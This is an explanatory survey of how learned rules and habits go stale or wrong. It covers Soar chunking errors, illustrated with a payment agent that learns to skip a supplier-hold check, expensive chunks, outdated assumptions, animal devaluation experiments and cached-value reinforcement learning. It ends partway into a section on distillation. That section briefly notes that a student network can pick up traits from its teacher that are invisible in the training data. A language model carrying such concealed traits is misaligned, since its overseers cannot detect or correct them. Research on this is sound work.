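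Soar's designers had assumed that preferences would only make a search faster, and that the rules for proposing operators and recognising success would contain every test needed for a correct result. In practice, it can make sense to put some of those tests in the preferences. For example, the manual describes an operator marked "worst", which the agent chooses only when it has no alternatives left. A chunk learned from that operator won't include the condition that the alternatives had failed.

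A designer can fix the payment chunk by adding the supplier test to the rule that proposes payment, or by turning on the add-osk setting, which makes Soar trace back through the preferences that led to the choice. But Soar can trace only preferences that a rule created. If the hold check is a rule that prohibits payment to suppliers on hold, that rule doesn't fire when the agent pays a supplier without a hold. There is then no prohibition to trace, so the chunk still lacks the check.

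Soar does not learn from **choices made by chance**. It flags an operator if the agent chose it at random, by numerical preferences or through reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), and checks for the flag during back-tracing. If the payment agent picks at random between two managers who could review an invoice, it must reason through that choice every time.

Running out of things to do can be a useful signal. Suppose the payment agent has five fraud checks, each an operator that removes itself from consideration once it has run. After the fifth check, the agent has nothing left to do and reaches a no-change impasse. A designer could write a rule that reports "checks complete" when this impasse occurs.

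That report depends only on the existence of the impasse, not on any fact in the outer state. A chunk for it would have no conditions, so Soar rejects it. But the report remains, and another rule may use it to approve the payment. The chunk for the approval will then leave out the requirement that the agent had run all five checks. To prevent this, the designer has to add a special test to the rule that recognises the impasse, a solution the manual calls "a bit of a hack". When Soar finds this test in the trace, it builds no chunk from the report or from any later result that depends on it.

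**Several matches that collapse into one** caused the double order when two managers approved the same purchase. To represent the reasoning correctly, Soar would need a single condition meaning "at least one of these approvals exists", which chunking can't build. The designer can avoid the problem by putting the note in the outer state. The chunk that places the order then tests for the note, and there is only one note however many managers approved.

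**Facts recalled from long-term memory** can make a chunk wrong even if the facts never change. Suppose a supplier has two bank accounts, and the agent retrieves whichever one is most active in its memory, perhaps because it used that account recently. The same request might retrieve the other account on another day. Chunking has no access to the reasons memory returned a fact, so it can't add them to the chunk as conditions.

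The remedy depends on whether the agent should keep relying on the recalled fact. If it should, the designer can have the agent retrieve the fact in a higher-level state, where it can become a condition of the chunk. If the fact is an instruction the agent is supposed to absorb, the manual recommends that the agent recall it into the substate, and that the rules using it also test the corresponding objects in the outer state. The chunk can then work without the instruction while still checking for those objects.

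### Explanation-based behaviour summarization

Older versions of chunking had trouble producing rules that were general enough. In Soar 9.4, back-tracing used a record of which facts rules had matched, but not why they had matched. Soar could replace an object's internal label with a variable, but it kept every other value unchanged. A chunk that the payment agent learned from an invoice for order 4471 would have worked only for that order.

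Soar 9.6 uses a redesigned method called explanation-based behaviour summarization. It also records the rules themselves, including which terms were variables and what limits the rules placed on them. It is related to an older method, explanation-based generalization, which works out why one example succeeds and generalises from the explanation. Rosenbloom and Laird (1986), in *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar*, had already described chunking as similar to this older method, but not the same.

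The new method gives each variable an identity, which represents what the variable refers to. If one rule writes a note and another reads it, the variables in corresponding positions share an identity. In the payment agent, Match writes a note about an invoice and Pay reads it, so Soar treats both rules as referring to the same invoice. Variables don't share an identity just because their values are equal. If an invoice for 12 boxes refers to order number 12, the chunk won't require the number of boxes to equal the order number.

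Some values do have to stay fixed. If a rule requires an invoice to be in euros, "euros" is a constant in that rule, and Soar keeps it in the chunk. Soar also carries over limits on variables. Suppose Match copies the invoice's amount into a scratch note in the substate, and a later rule checks that the amount in the note is below 500. Soar attaches this limit to the amount's identity, so the chunk applies it to the amount on the original invoice.

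In one of the manual's arithmetic examples, the agent subtracts 7 from 500 column by column and has to borrow from the 5 because the next column contains a zero. The chunk from Soar 9.4 applies only when the top digits are 5, 0 and 0 and the digit below is 7, and it always gives the answer 3. The chunk from Soar 9.6 applies whenever the top digit is smaller than the one below it, the next top digit is zero, and the one after that is at least 1, so it can also find the last digit of 402 − 8. Because its chunks are more general, the same agent needs only 8 rules instead of 1,263.

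Both arithmetic chunks also contain a test for absence, which requires that the agent hasn't already changed the top digit in the current column by borrowing from it. Without this test, a chunk could subtract from the old digit and get the wrong answer. Soar could keep the test because the columns are part of the outer state. The payment agent's hold note was in the substate, so the new method loses the test for the note's absence, as the old one did.

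The redesign therefore makes a missing hold check more serious. Under the old method, the payment chunk would also have lacked the check, but its needless detail would have limited it to paying invoices for order 4471. Under the new method, it can pay any invoice that matches an order.

In other cases, Soar narrows a rule to keep it correct. Suppose one rule adds two numbers and another returns the total only if it is less than 5. A Soar rule can't test a sum in its conditions, so Soar fixes both numbers at the values they had. The resulting chunk is correct but works only for those two numbers. When a rule tests that something is absent from the substate, however, Soar by default drops the test and keeps a chunk that may be over-general. Learned rules can also be slow, and *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* traces their excess computation to information lost during learning.

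### The errors Soar still allows

Correctness filters can stop Soar from learning a chunk if the reasoning behind it involved a known source of error. The manual suggests that in theory these filters could detect nearly all the known sources. It lists only one as available in Soar 9.6.0, the filter for absence tests in the substate, although it also says that Soar doesn't learn chunks that depend on chance. The next table shows the default behavior and what a designer can do about it.

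| Source of error | What Soar 9.6 does by default | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Absence tested in the substate | Drops the test and learns the chunk | Turn on the filter, or test the outer state |
| Preferences that affect correctness | Leaves them out of the chunk | Turn on add-osk, or move the tests into proposals |
| Choices made by chance | Refuses the chunk | Make the choice predictable if the agent needs to learn it |
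| Running out of things to do | May learn an over-general chunk from a later result | Add the special test that blocks learning |
| Several matches collapsed into one | Learns the chunk | Put the shared note in the outer state |
| Facts recalled into the substate | Leaves them out of the chunk | Recall them at a higher level, or also test matching objects in the outer state |

The filter for absence tests is off by default because many such tests are harmless. For example, a rule might write an answer in the substate only if one isn't already there. This test stops the agent from repeating itself, and a chunk can safely ignore it. But the filter blocks learning from this test just as it does from the payment agent's hold test. In some agents, these tests are so common that turning on the filter prevents Soar from learning any rules.

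The payment agent would have a similar problem. Each payment depends on the absence of a hold note, so the filter would stop the agent from learning a rule for paying any invoice. This would prevent the error, but the agent would have to reason through every payment from the beginning. Rewriting Pay to test the hold list is better, because the agent can then learn a fast rule that still checks for holds. However, the designer has to know which absence tests matter, and the filter can't identify them.

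The add-osk setting is off by default because tracing preferences takes extra computation and many agents don't need it. The manual recommends considering it for agents whose preferences in a substate depend on facts in the outer state. Even with the setting on, Soar doesn't trace every preference. If two rules create the same kind of preference for an operator, Soar traces only the first one it finds, because including both could make the chunk too specific.

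Soar counts some of the errors it doesn't block. Its statistics show how many chunks relied on an absence in the substate and how many chunks tested facts from long-term memory, but they don't separate harmful cases from harmless ones. An explainer tool lets users examine the reasoning behind a particular chunk. The statistics don't count collapsed matches, so a designer may first learn of that error when an agent places the same order twice.

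## Learned rules that are slow or out of date, 1988 to 2003

Even a chunk with all the right conditions can change what an agent does, because checking those conditions takes time. Chunking is a form of explanation-based learning. PRODIGY, a problem-solving program from the 1980s, also used explanation-based learning to acquire rules for guiding its searches. In *Acquiring effective search control rules*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) pointed out that these rules help only if they save more time than the program spends checking whether they apply.

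In the thesis *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* (1996), Kim credits Minton with finding that a program often takes longer to solve problems after learning rules than before. This is called the utility problem. PRODIGY dealt with it by estimating how much time each rule used and saved, and switching off those that used more than they saved. In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990), Etzioni argued that PRODIGY's success depended on finding nonrecursive explanations, which don't apply the same piece of reasoning within itself. Explanation-based learning failed to speed up some other kinds of problem.

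A program can slow down because it has too many rules. Researchers largely solved this problem in the 1990s, when Doorenbos showed that a system could learn over a million rules while its running time grew more slowly than the number of rules. A single rule can also be very slow by itself.

### Expensive chunks

Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured the effect of chunking on eight Soar tasks. They counted the actions that rules carried out and measured the matching time per action. In the last column, a number below 1 means the agent spent more time matching after learning than before.

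| Task | Actions fell by a factor of | Time per action rose by a factor of | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Puzzle | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.99 |
| Two queens | 5.2 | 17 | 0.32 |
| Grid | 13.5 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Magic square | 6.6 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Syllogisms | 11.6 | 1.1 | 10.27 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 | 1.2 | 5.16 |
| Water jug | 9.1 | 1.8 | 5.22 |
| Farmer | 11.1 | 2.2 | 5.04 |

Chunking greatly reduced the number of actions in every task. But in the magic square task, where the agent arranges the numbers 1 to 9 so that every line has the same sum, five chunks made matching take four times as long. Laird and colleagues had counted the states their agent examined on the Eight Puzzle, and by that measure chunking looked like a clear success. Tambe and colleagues measured matching time in their version and found no gain.

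The slowdown comes from the way Soar matches rules. Suppose an agent finding its way across a grid learns a rule for six-step routes. The rule's conditions require the starting point to be next to a second point, which is next to a third, and so on to the goal. When the agent first solved the problem, its preferences determined which way it went, so it followed one route. The matcher can't use those preferences, so it looks for every combination of points that fits the conditions, and each point may have four neighbours.

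If a rule has D conditions, and each one can extend every partial match in B ways, the total number of partial matches is:

B + B² + … + Bᴰ

With four neighbours and six steps, the total is 5,460. In a real learned rule for this task, the count rose from 4 to 16, 64, 255, 1,011 and then 3,989 as the matcher worked through successive conditions. The agent had replaced a short search with a single rule, but matching that rule required a much bigger search.

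This growth requires facts with several values, such as a point with several neighbours. Tambe and colleagues also found that poorly ordered conditions accounted for about 50% to 75% of the matching work in the four slow tasks. But their program for finding the best order could take up to an hour on one rule, and even the best order doesn't prevent exponential growth in general. Matching these rules is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

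Tambe and colleagues restricted the language in which designers write Soar's rules and facts, ruling out the representations that lead to chunks that are slow to match. The time needed to match a chunk then grows only in proportion to its size. But designers may need many more rules to describe the same task, and the agent may learn rules that are too specific to be much use. These are serious drawbacks in a solution to a rare problem, since they found only the four slow tasks among several dozen.

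### Acting under a deadline

A slow rule can change what an agent does even if it always gives the right answer. Suppose the payment agent has one second to block a payment before the bank sends it. Reasoning step by step, the agent finds a hold on the supplier in 0.4 seconds and blocks the payment. It then learns a chunk with exactly the right conditions, but the chunk takes two seconds to match, so the bank sends the next payment to a supplier on hold. The chunk is still correct by the Soar manual's standard, which is based on results and not on how long they take.

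An agent that reasons in steps can also check the clock between steps and act on what it has found so far. It can't do this during matching. Tambe and colleagues explain that the matcher always runs to completion, and that nothing the agent knows can shorten or stop it. Soar also matches all its rules before any of them fire, so one chunk that is slow to match can delay unrelated decisions.

A good average doesn't solve this problem, because an agent might be five times faster on most invoices and still miss the deadline on the few that need blocking. Kim and Rosenbloom wanted a guarantee that a learned rule would never take more computation than the reasoning it replaced. In an article also titled *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, they write that the only other option for agents working in real time and without supervision had been to turn off this kind of learning.

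### Where the extra cost comes from

Kim and Rosenbloom replaced chunking with a more standard form of explanation-based learning and divided it into stages. They ran the unfinished rule after each stage and counted its partial matches to see where the matching work increased. They found three causes, and in each case the learning method had discarded information that made the original reasoning efficient.

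It had dropped the preferences that guided the search, which made the rules more general. The same omission caused wrong payments in the payment agent. Here the answer is still correct, but the matcher has to try every route.

The method also produced rules that repeat work when two routes lead to the same point. Soar records that point in memory once and continues from there, but a learned rule treats the two routes as separate partial matches and extends both. In a small grid, six two-step routes led to only four points, so the rule did 50% more work at that stage.

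Finally, the learned rule lost the grouping of its conditions. The original rules might check two groups of facts separately and then combine the results. The learned rule puts all the conditions in one list, so the matcher starts combining the groups before it has finished checking them. In one example, this raised the number of partial matches from 43 to between 48 and 64, depending on the order of the conditions.

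Kim and Rosenbloom changed the algorithm to keep all this information. The new rules include the preferences, merge duplicates and preserve the grouping. To prove that the amount of matching is bounded, they go through the stages one at a time. At each stage, every part of the rule corresponds to a different part of the original reasoning and has no more facts to match than that part had. The finished rule therefore can't produce more partial matches than the reasoning did in the same situation.

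The grid rule had reached 3,989 partial matches at one condition, but its new version never exceeded 4. The ordinary learned rules made the agent about eight times slower than no learning on six-step routes and about eighty times slower on seven-step routes. With the new rules, it took less than half the time it needed without learning. In a task of placing four queens on a small board so that none could attack another, one ordinary rule produced over eight million partial matches and the program ran out of memory. The new rules made this task three to four times faster than it was without learning.

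The guarantee applies only when the agent uses the rule in the situation where it learned it. In another situation, the rule may fire first and keep the agent from finding a quicker method. Kim and Rosenbloom compare this to the Einstellung effect that Luchins found in people. Their proof also leaves out over-general rules, and it doesn't help if the original reasoning was too slow for the deadline.

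The new rules are also narrower, because they apply only where the same preferences would have guided the search. They are harder to read because their conditions are in nested groups with shared parts, which is a drawback for a reviewer who checks an agent by printing its rules.

### Assumptions that outlive their reasons

An agent can also go wrong because the world changes while it is still reasoning. In *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, Wray and Laird (2003) distinguish two kinds of note that an agent makes in a substate, entailments and assumptions. Soar automatically withdraws an entailment when the facts that support it change, but an assumption stays until a rule removes it. Agents need assumptions for tasks such as counting, where they must remember a running total.

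The main example comes from TacAir-Soar, a system whose agents fly simulated military aircraft. When an agent has permission to use deadly force, it makes an offensive attack if friendly planes equal or outnumber enemy planes, and a defensive attack otherwise. Suppose it counts two friendly planes and three enemy planes, stores these totals as assumptions, and begins a defensive attack. Then one enemy plane flees. The agent should switch to an offensive attack, but its stored count of enemy planes is still three. Other friendly agents may be relying on it to attack offensively.

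A reviewer would find no error in the rules for counting planes and choosing an attack, but nothing makes the agent count the planes again.

### Conditions that never hold together

If the agent compiles reasoning like this, it can learn a rule that combines facts from different times. Wray, Laird and Jones described this problem in *Compilation of Non-Contemporaneous Constraints* (1996). Wray and Laird later illustrated it with a red light and a green light, which two simple rules can turn into a full example. Suppose a robot has to stop at a crossing before it goes over:

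| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | the light is red | note in the substate that the robot has stopped |
| Cross | the substate has a note that the robot has stopped, and the light is green | choose to cross, in the outer state |

The robot arrives while the light is red, and Stop writes its note as an assumption. The light turns green, Cross fires, and Soar builds a chunk from the result. Back-tracing finds that Cross tested for a green light and for the note. It then finds that Stop wrote the note because the light was red. The chunk therefore needs both:

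```
(state <s> ^light <l>)
(<l> ^colour red)
(<l> ^colour green)
-->
(<s> ^action cross)
```

The chunk applies only when the light is red and green at once, so it never fires. Wray and Laird consider such a chunk useless but not dangerous, because a rule that never applies can't cause bad behaviour. The robot still has to reason through every crossing from the beginning, so a long list of learned rules doesn't show that an agent has compiled anything it can use.

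In 1996, Wray and colleagues tried the most promising of several remedies in Soar and reported that it eliminated the problem in some situations. The 2003 solution instead prevents the outdated assumption that causes the problem.

### Dynamic Hierarchical Justification

Wray and Laird considered several ways to remove outdated assumptions. One was for the designer to write extra rules, such as one that clears the count whenever a plane leaves. But the designer has to anticipate every change that might matter to every substate, and TacAir-Soar had over 450 kinds of subtask, sometimes stacked more than ten deep. Wray and Laird found that writing these rules took a lot of work and that the agents still failed in ways that were hard to reproduce.

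Soar could instead keep a separate record of the outer facts behind each assumption, and withdraw the assumption when one of those facts changed. Members of the Soar group built this, and it at least doubled the running time of a flight-simulator agent. Soar had to keep old assumptions in case it needed to restore them, so the stored material kept growing during long manoeuvres.

Older versions of Soar had a safeguard that needed less computation but was incomplete. They recorded the facts that led the agent to open a substate in a list called a support set, and deleted the substate if any of those facts changed. But the list was fixed when the substate opened, so if the agent later based an assumption on another fact, Soar didn't add that fact to the list.

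In Dynamic Hierarchical Justification, whenever the agent makes an assumption in a substate, Soar traces it back to the outer facts it depends on and adds them to the support set. If any fact in the set changes, Soar deletes the whole substate, and the agent restarts that reasoning if it still needs it. This is cruder than withdrawing one assumption at a time, but Soar has to inspect each note only once.

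With this method, Soar would delete the count when the plane fled, and the agent would count again. At the crossing, Soar would delete the robot's note as soon as the light stopped being red, so no chunk could combine red with green. If the robot needs to remember that it stopped, its designer has to put the note in the top-level state. The chunk can then test for that note and a green light, which can both be present at the same time.

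### What the experiments found

Wray and Laird compared agents that used fixed support sets with versions converted to the new method. One agent built three-block towers from 981 starting positions. Two others flew patrols in a smaller version of TacAir-Soar, one as lead and the other as its wing. Wray and Laird ran each patrol agent about 50 times. The table shows averages before and after the conversion.

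| Agent | Rules | Rule firings | Processor time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 188 → 175 | 720 → 856 | 413 → 392 |
| Lead aircraft | 591 → 539 | 2,438 → 2,064 | 1,683 → 1,030 |
| Wing aircraft | 591 → 539 | 16,540 → 6,321 | 12,576 → 2,175 |

All three agents needed fewer rules and less time, but the new method was only part of the reason. The blocks agent made 62% more decisions because it kept restarting subtasks. It still finished slightly sooner, mainly because its new rules happened to be faster to match, and Wray and Laird warn that this may not happen elsewhere. The wing aircraft improved so much largely because its designers moved its steering commands to the top-level state. Different subtasks could then access those commands, so they stopped issuing the same one twice.

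The conversion also exposed problems in the old agents. The blocks agent had no rules for starting a task with a block already in its gripper, because its designer had assumed this would never happen. Some of the aircraft rules depended on outdated information, for example as a signal to clean up after a subtask. Wray and Laird had to modify about 40% of the aircraft rules.

In a separate test, the researchers moved a block while the agent was working. The old agent failed because its designer had assumed that blocks stay where they are. The new agent dropped the outdated subtask and carried on, without any extra rules for handling moved blocks.

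The main drawback was slower reactions. When an enemy plane came within range, the old agent took an average of 0.268 seconds to launch a missile, and the new one took 0.945 seconds. The new agent kept restarting parts of the launch as the planes moved, which improved its aim. No extra enemy planes escaped in these runs, but the delay could matter in a task with a tighter deadline. A designer can stop the restarts by copying the relevant facts into the top-level state at the start of the launch, but the agent will then ignore any changes to those facts until the launch is finished.

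Sudden interruptions can also leave a job half done. Wray and Laird give the example of a cook who has to take an injured child to hospital and should turn off the stove first. If Soar deletes the cooking subtask, the agent needs a separate rule, and a note in the top-level state, to remind it about the stove.

Soar doesn't automatically remove assumptions from the top-level state, because there is no higher level whose facts could change. A "no hold" note stored there would go out of date just as the payment agent's cached one did, unless the designer has written a rule to remove it.

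## Habits and stored values, 1981 to the present

Animals can also act on stored knowledge that is out of date. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food sometimes keeps pressing after it no longer wants the food. Since 1981, psychologists have used this behavior to tell whether an animal is acting out of habit or on what it now knows about the outcome.

### The devaluation experiment

There were two main theories of why a trained rat presses a lever. In Tolman's, the rat knows what the action leads to, so it should press less when it no longer wants that outcome (Drummond and Niv, 2024). In Thorndike's, reward strengthens a link between the situation and the action that doesn't include the outcome, so the rat should keep pressing.

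Both theories predict the same behaviour while the rat still wants the food. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished between them by making the food unwanted. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet and gave them another kind for free. According to *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019), the researchers then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one kind of pellet, until they refused to eat it. This was the pellet they had worked for in the experimental group and the free one in the control group. The researchers then returned the lever and measured how much each group pressed it when pressing produced no food.

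The experimenters withheld food because a rat that got an unpleasant pellet after each press could learn to stop pressing. Rats also slow down when no food comes, so the important result is the difference between the groups. Illness alone can't explain that difference, because both groups had been ill.

In two experiments, rats that had come to dislike the pellet they had worked for pressed the lever less than the control group. They had learned separately that pressing produced this pellet and that the pellet was now unpleasant, and they had to combine the two to press less. This supports Tolman's theory, at least for these rats.

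### When a habit forms

The result changed with more training. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) summarises a 1982 study in which Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500. After the food was devalued, the rats with 100 pressed less than rats whose food was still good, but the rats with 500 pressed just as much, as Thorndike's theory would predict.

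The effect of devaluation also depends on the reward schedule, not just the amount of training. Several earlier devaluation experiments had found no effect, and Perez and Dickinson point out that they all used interval schedules. On an interval schedule, the next pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster brings little extra food. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, where each press has the same chance of producing a pellet. When researchers later matched the two schedules for either the chance of reward per press or the rate of reward, devaluation affected only the rats trained on the ratio schedule.

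In *Actions and habits* (1985), Dickinson argued that a habit forms when an animal stops experiencing a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets. This can happen quickly on an interval schedule, or after long training on a ratio schedule if the animal settles into a steady rate and no longer sees what happens when it presses more or less.

Having a choice during training also matters. Rats that could choose between two levers, each producing a different food, stayed sensitive to devaluation despite extensive training. Klossek and colleagues found something similar in 42 children aged three and four, who touched butterfly icons to play cartoon clips. Half of them saw both icons on every trial, and the others saw one at a time. Each group played about ten clips from each of two cartoons. The researchers then made one cartoon boring by showing its three clips five times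 each. The children who had a choice now preferred the icon for the other cartoon, but the rest were not sensitive to the change. Twenty trials is too few to count as overtraining, so the number of repetitions doesn't reliably predict whether a habit will form.

Other rat experiments don't follow the simple pattern either. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats with at least 100 training sessions still pressed less for alcohol if they had just been given some. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, reported that rats on an interval schedule were sensitive to devaluation in the middle of training but not at the beginning or the end. Long practice can't explain the insensitivity at the beginning.

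### Planning and cached values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained these results with two kinds of reinforcement learning. In their version of the task, the rat has to press the lever and then enter the food magazine, where the pellet arrives. Each action has a value, written Q, which is the chance of eventually getting a valued outcome if the rat takes that action and chooses well afterwards:

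Q(s, a) = sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and T is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The last term is the value of the best action available in s′. At the end of the task, the value is what the outcome is worth.

In model-based control, an agent plans with a stored model of the task. It remembers where each action leads and what each outcome is worth, and calculates the value of each action, Q, when it has to choose. In model-free control, the agent skips this calculation and looks up a cached value, stored as a single number for each action. The agent can't tell from that number which food the action produced or why the action was worth taking.

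A model-free agent can learn its numbers through temporal-difference learning, which corrects each value a little after every step:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The reward just received is r, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent has now found and what it expected. (Many versions also reduce the value of later rewards, but the example here doesn't.)

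Suppose a rat has a cached value of 1 for both actions, its learning rate is 0.1, and the food is now worth 0. When the rat enters the magazine and eats, it gets a reward of 0 and the trial ends, so the new value of entering is 1 + 0.1 × (0 − 1) = 0.9. Each further trial multiplies this value by 0.9, so after n trials it is 0.9ⁿ. It is 0.53 after six trials and falls below one half on the seventh.

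The value of the lever press takes even longer to fall, because the agent updates it toward the cached value of entering the magazine. On the first trial that cached value is still 1, so the lever press's value doesn't change. After n trials it is 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ × (0.9 + 0.1n), so it first falls below one half after 17 trials.

| Trials with the unwanted food | Cached value of entering the magazine | Cached value of pressing the lever | Planner's value for both |
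|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0 |

The planner corrects both values before the first trial if it has learned that the food is bad. A model-free agent may also have learned this by eating the food elsewhere, but Daw and colleagues note that its cached values don't change until it experiences the action producing that food.

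The payment agent could make the same error. Suppose it has a cached value of 1 for paying a certain supplier and 0.5 for referring the invoice to a manager, and it always takes the action with the higher value. If the supplier goes on hold and each payment now earns 0, the agent will make seven wrong payments before it starts referring the invoices, even if somebody tells it the result of each payment.

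### Which system takes control

Planning and caching can give an animal different values for the same action, so something has to determine which one it uses. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. In their model, each system keeps a distribution of possible values for every action, and the variance of that distribution measures its uncertainty.

Early in training, the planner is more certain because it makes better use of limited experience. One new observation immediately changes its values for every action that could lead to the observed state, while temporal-difference learning passes the information back one step at a time. Both systems become more certain with training. But Daw and colleagues assume that each step of the planner's search adds small errors that more practice doesn't remove. Looking up a cached value avoids these errors.

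In their simulations, the cache eventually took control of the lever press, which is two steps from the food, while the planner kept control of entering the magazine, which is one step away. The planner kept control of both steps when the rat could either press a lever or pull a chain, each for a different food, because the same amount of experience was spread across more possibilities. These results broadly match those from rats, although the evidence about entering the magazine is weaker, because in the main experiment they cite, that effect was statistically significant only after the researchers combined several groups of animals.

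The model gives a good reason for having two systems, but its explanation of overtraining depends on the assumed planning errors. Without them, the planner might stay more certain than the other system however long training lasted. Daw and colleagues were trying to explain the general pattern of results, not exact response rates.

Choosing between the cache and the planner by uncertainty can fail when circumstances change suddenly. If a rat becomes ill after eating the food in its home cage, its cached value for pressing the lever becomes wrong but no less certain. The cache therefore still controls the rat's behavior, even though the planner's answer is already correct.

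Experiments on rats with brain damage support the idea that both systems can coexist. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn the task fairly normally but stay sensitive to devaluation even after overtraining. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive. In overtrained rats, damage to another frontal area, the infralimbic cortex, restores sensitivity to devaluation. These rats must still have had the knowledge they needed for planning, much as a Soar agent keeps its original rules after a chunk has made them unnecessary.

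Other researchers put more weight on the time and computation that planning requires. Kool (2018) points out that a planner can pursue a new goal without relearning its whole model, but needs more of both than an agent that looks up cached values. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* treats the choice between habit and planning as a trade-off between acting quickly and choosing accurately. This resembles Heckerman and colleagues' calculation of when a quick table is better than a slow diagnosis. The trade-off also suggests another way to keep an animal planning, which is to penalize mistakes more heavily or give it more time.

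### The successor representation

Some agents store more than a single value but less than a full model. The successor representation, which Dayan proposed in 1993, records how often the agent can expect to visit each later state from where it is now. It stores what each state is worth separately and combines the two when it needs a value:

value of s = sum over s′ of (expected visits to s′ from s) × (reward at s′)

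Suppose an agent can enter a building by the left or the right door. The left door opens onto a corridor that leads to a room with food worth 10, and the right door opens onto a corridor that leads to an empty room. From the left door, the agent expects one visit to the food room and none to the empty room, so the left door is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. The right door is worth 0 by the same calculation.

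Suppose somebody moves the food to the second room, and the agent finds out by being placed directly in each room. It updates the two rewards, and the next time it calculates the values, the left door is worth 0 and the right door 10. It can switch doors without having walked the new route.

If somebody instead swaps where the corridors lead, the agent can choose the wrong door. It may discover the swap by being placed in each corridor, but its stored visits from the doors still reflect the old layout. It will keep choosing the left door until it has walked in through the doors enough times to correct those stored visits.

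| What changed | Agent with cached values | Agent with a successor representation | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food moved to the other room | Left (wrong) | Right | Right |
| The corridors swapped | Left (wrong) | Left (wrong) | Right |

A standard devaluation test changes only what the food is worth, so an agent with a successor representation would pass it and look like a planner. To tell the two apart, a researcher would also have to change where an action leads. The expected visits stored in the representation depend on how the agent was behaving when it learned them. If a new reward makes a different turn worthwhile, the agent can undervalue the door leading to that turn because it rarely took the turn before.

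### Action sequences

*Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) proposes that practice joins actions into a sequence, which the animal then chooses as a whole. This would explain habits without needing a cached value for every action. Once the sequence starts, each action triggers the next, and the animal doesn't check the result of each step. It can therefore plan which sequence to run and still miss an important change partway through. Anderson had a similar worry about people who practise a procedure so often that they stop considering whether pulling a lever is safe.

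In the payment agent, the sequence might be to match the invoice, search for a hold and pay. If the agent runs these steps as a unit, it will search for a hold every time but pay even when it finds one. This is harder to spot than a missing check, because an auditor who looked only for evidence of the search would find it in every record. The repair is different too. Correcting the stored value of paying wouldn't make the agent use the search result. The agent would have to break up the sequence and decide after the search whether to pay.

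### Habits in people

The evidence that practice alone makes people insensitive to devaluation is weak. In Luchins's Einstellung experiments, people got stuck on practised methods, but they still wanted the result. In 2018, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that they could find only one published experiment in which longer training had made people keep working for something they no longer wanted. In that 2009 study, 31 people learned to press keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until they were full. Those who had trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack than those who had trained for one day.

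De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce a similar effect and failed each time. In their first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each warning signal and the other 33 times. The researchers then disconnected one of the shock devices and told the students. On average, the students cut their responses to that device's signal by 74%, and to the other signal by 2%. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

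The second experiment used unpleasant noises and gave people 4, 48 or 96 practice trials with each signal. People with 48 trials differed somewhat from those with 4, but people with 96 did not, which is hard to explain if practice was steadily building a habit. The third gave people up to 160 repetitions in a game where some coins later lost their value. The last two repeated the 2009 snack task, and neither reproduced its result.

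These failures don't show that overtraining has no effect on people. In the shock experiment, a statistical comparison favoured the explanation without a training effect by a factor of only 1.77, which is very weak evidence. Even 160 repetitions are few compared with years of locking the same front door. Planning may also have been easy, because the researchers had told people exactly which threat was gone, and everyone in the first two experiments could recall which signal went with which response.

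The results also affect how researchers interpret devaluation tests in patients. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, have continued to respond in these tests more than healthy people. Unusually strong habits could explain this, but de Wit and colleagues think their own results fit better with a problem in planning. A devaluation test alone can't separate these explanations, because either would make a person keep responding.

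*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) used a test in which the reward stays desirable but responding now prevents it. A person acting out of habit should keep responding. This test didn't detect habits either, so the way researchers had devalued the outcomes probably doesn't fully explain the earlier failures. Either the training hadn't produced habits, or neither test is good at finding them in people.

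Positive results can also mislead. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers can mistake planned actions for habits if they don't devalue the outcome enough. Someone who has eaten a lot of crisps but still wants a few more has a reason to keep pressing the key for them. Adams and Dickinson avoided this problem by devaluing the pellets until their rats refused them, which is harder to do with people and snacks.

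## What a student network copies from its teacher, 2015 to 2026

A student network can learn from its teacher's full output on thousands or millions of examples, which gives it far more information than the single number in a cached value. Even so, it often behaves differently from the teacher, and it can pick up traits that nobody can see in the training data.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation and gave it its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained a single network to imitate the averaged predictions of a group of networks, called an ensemble. An ensemble is often more accurate than one network, but it is too slow for a product with many users. Later researchers used the same idea to train networks on the results of search and on the written reasoning of language models.

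### Soft targets and temperature

A network that sorts inputs into classes first gives each class a score, called a logit. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ sum over j of exp(zⱼ / T)

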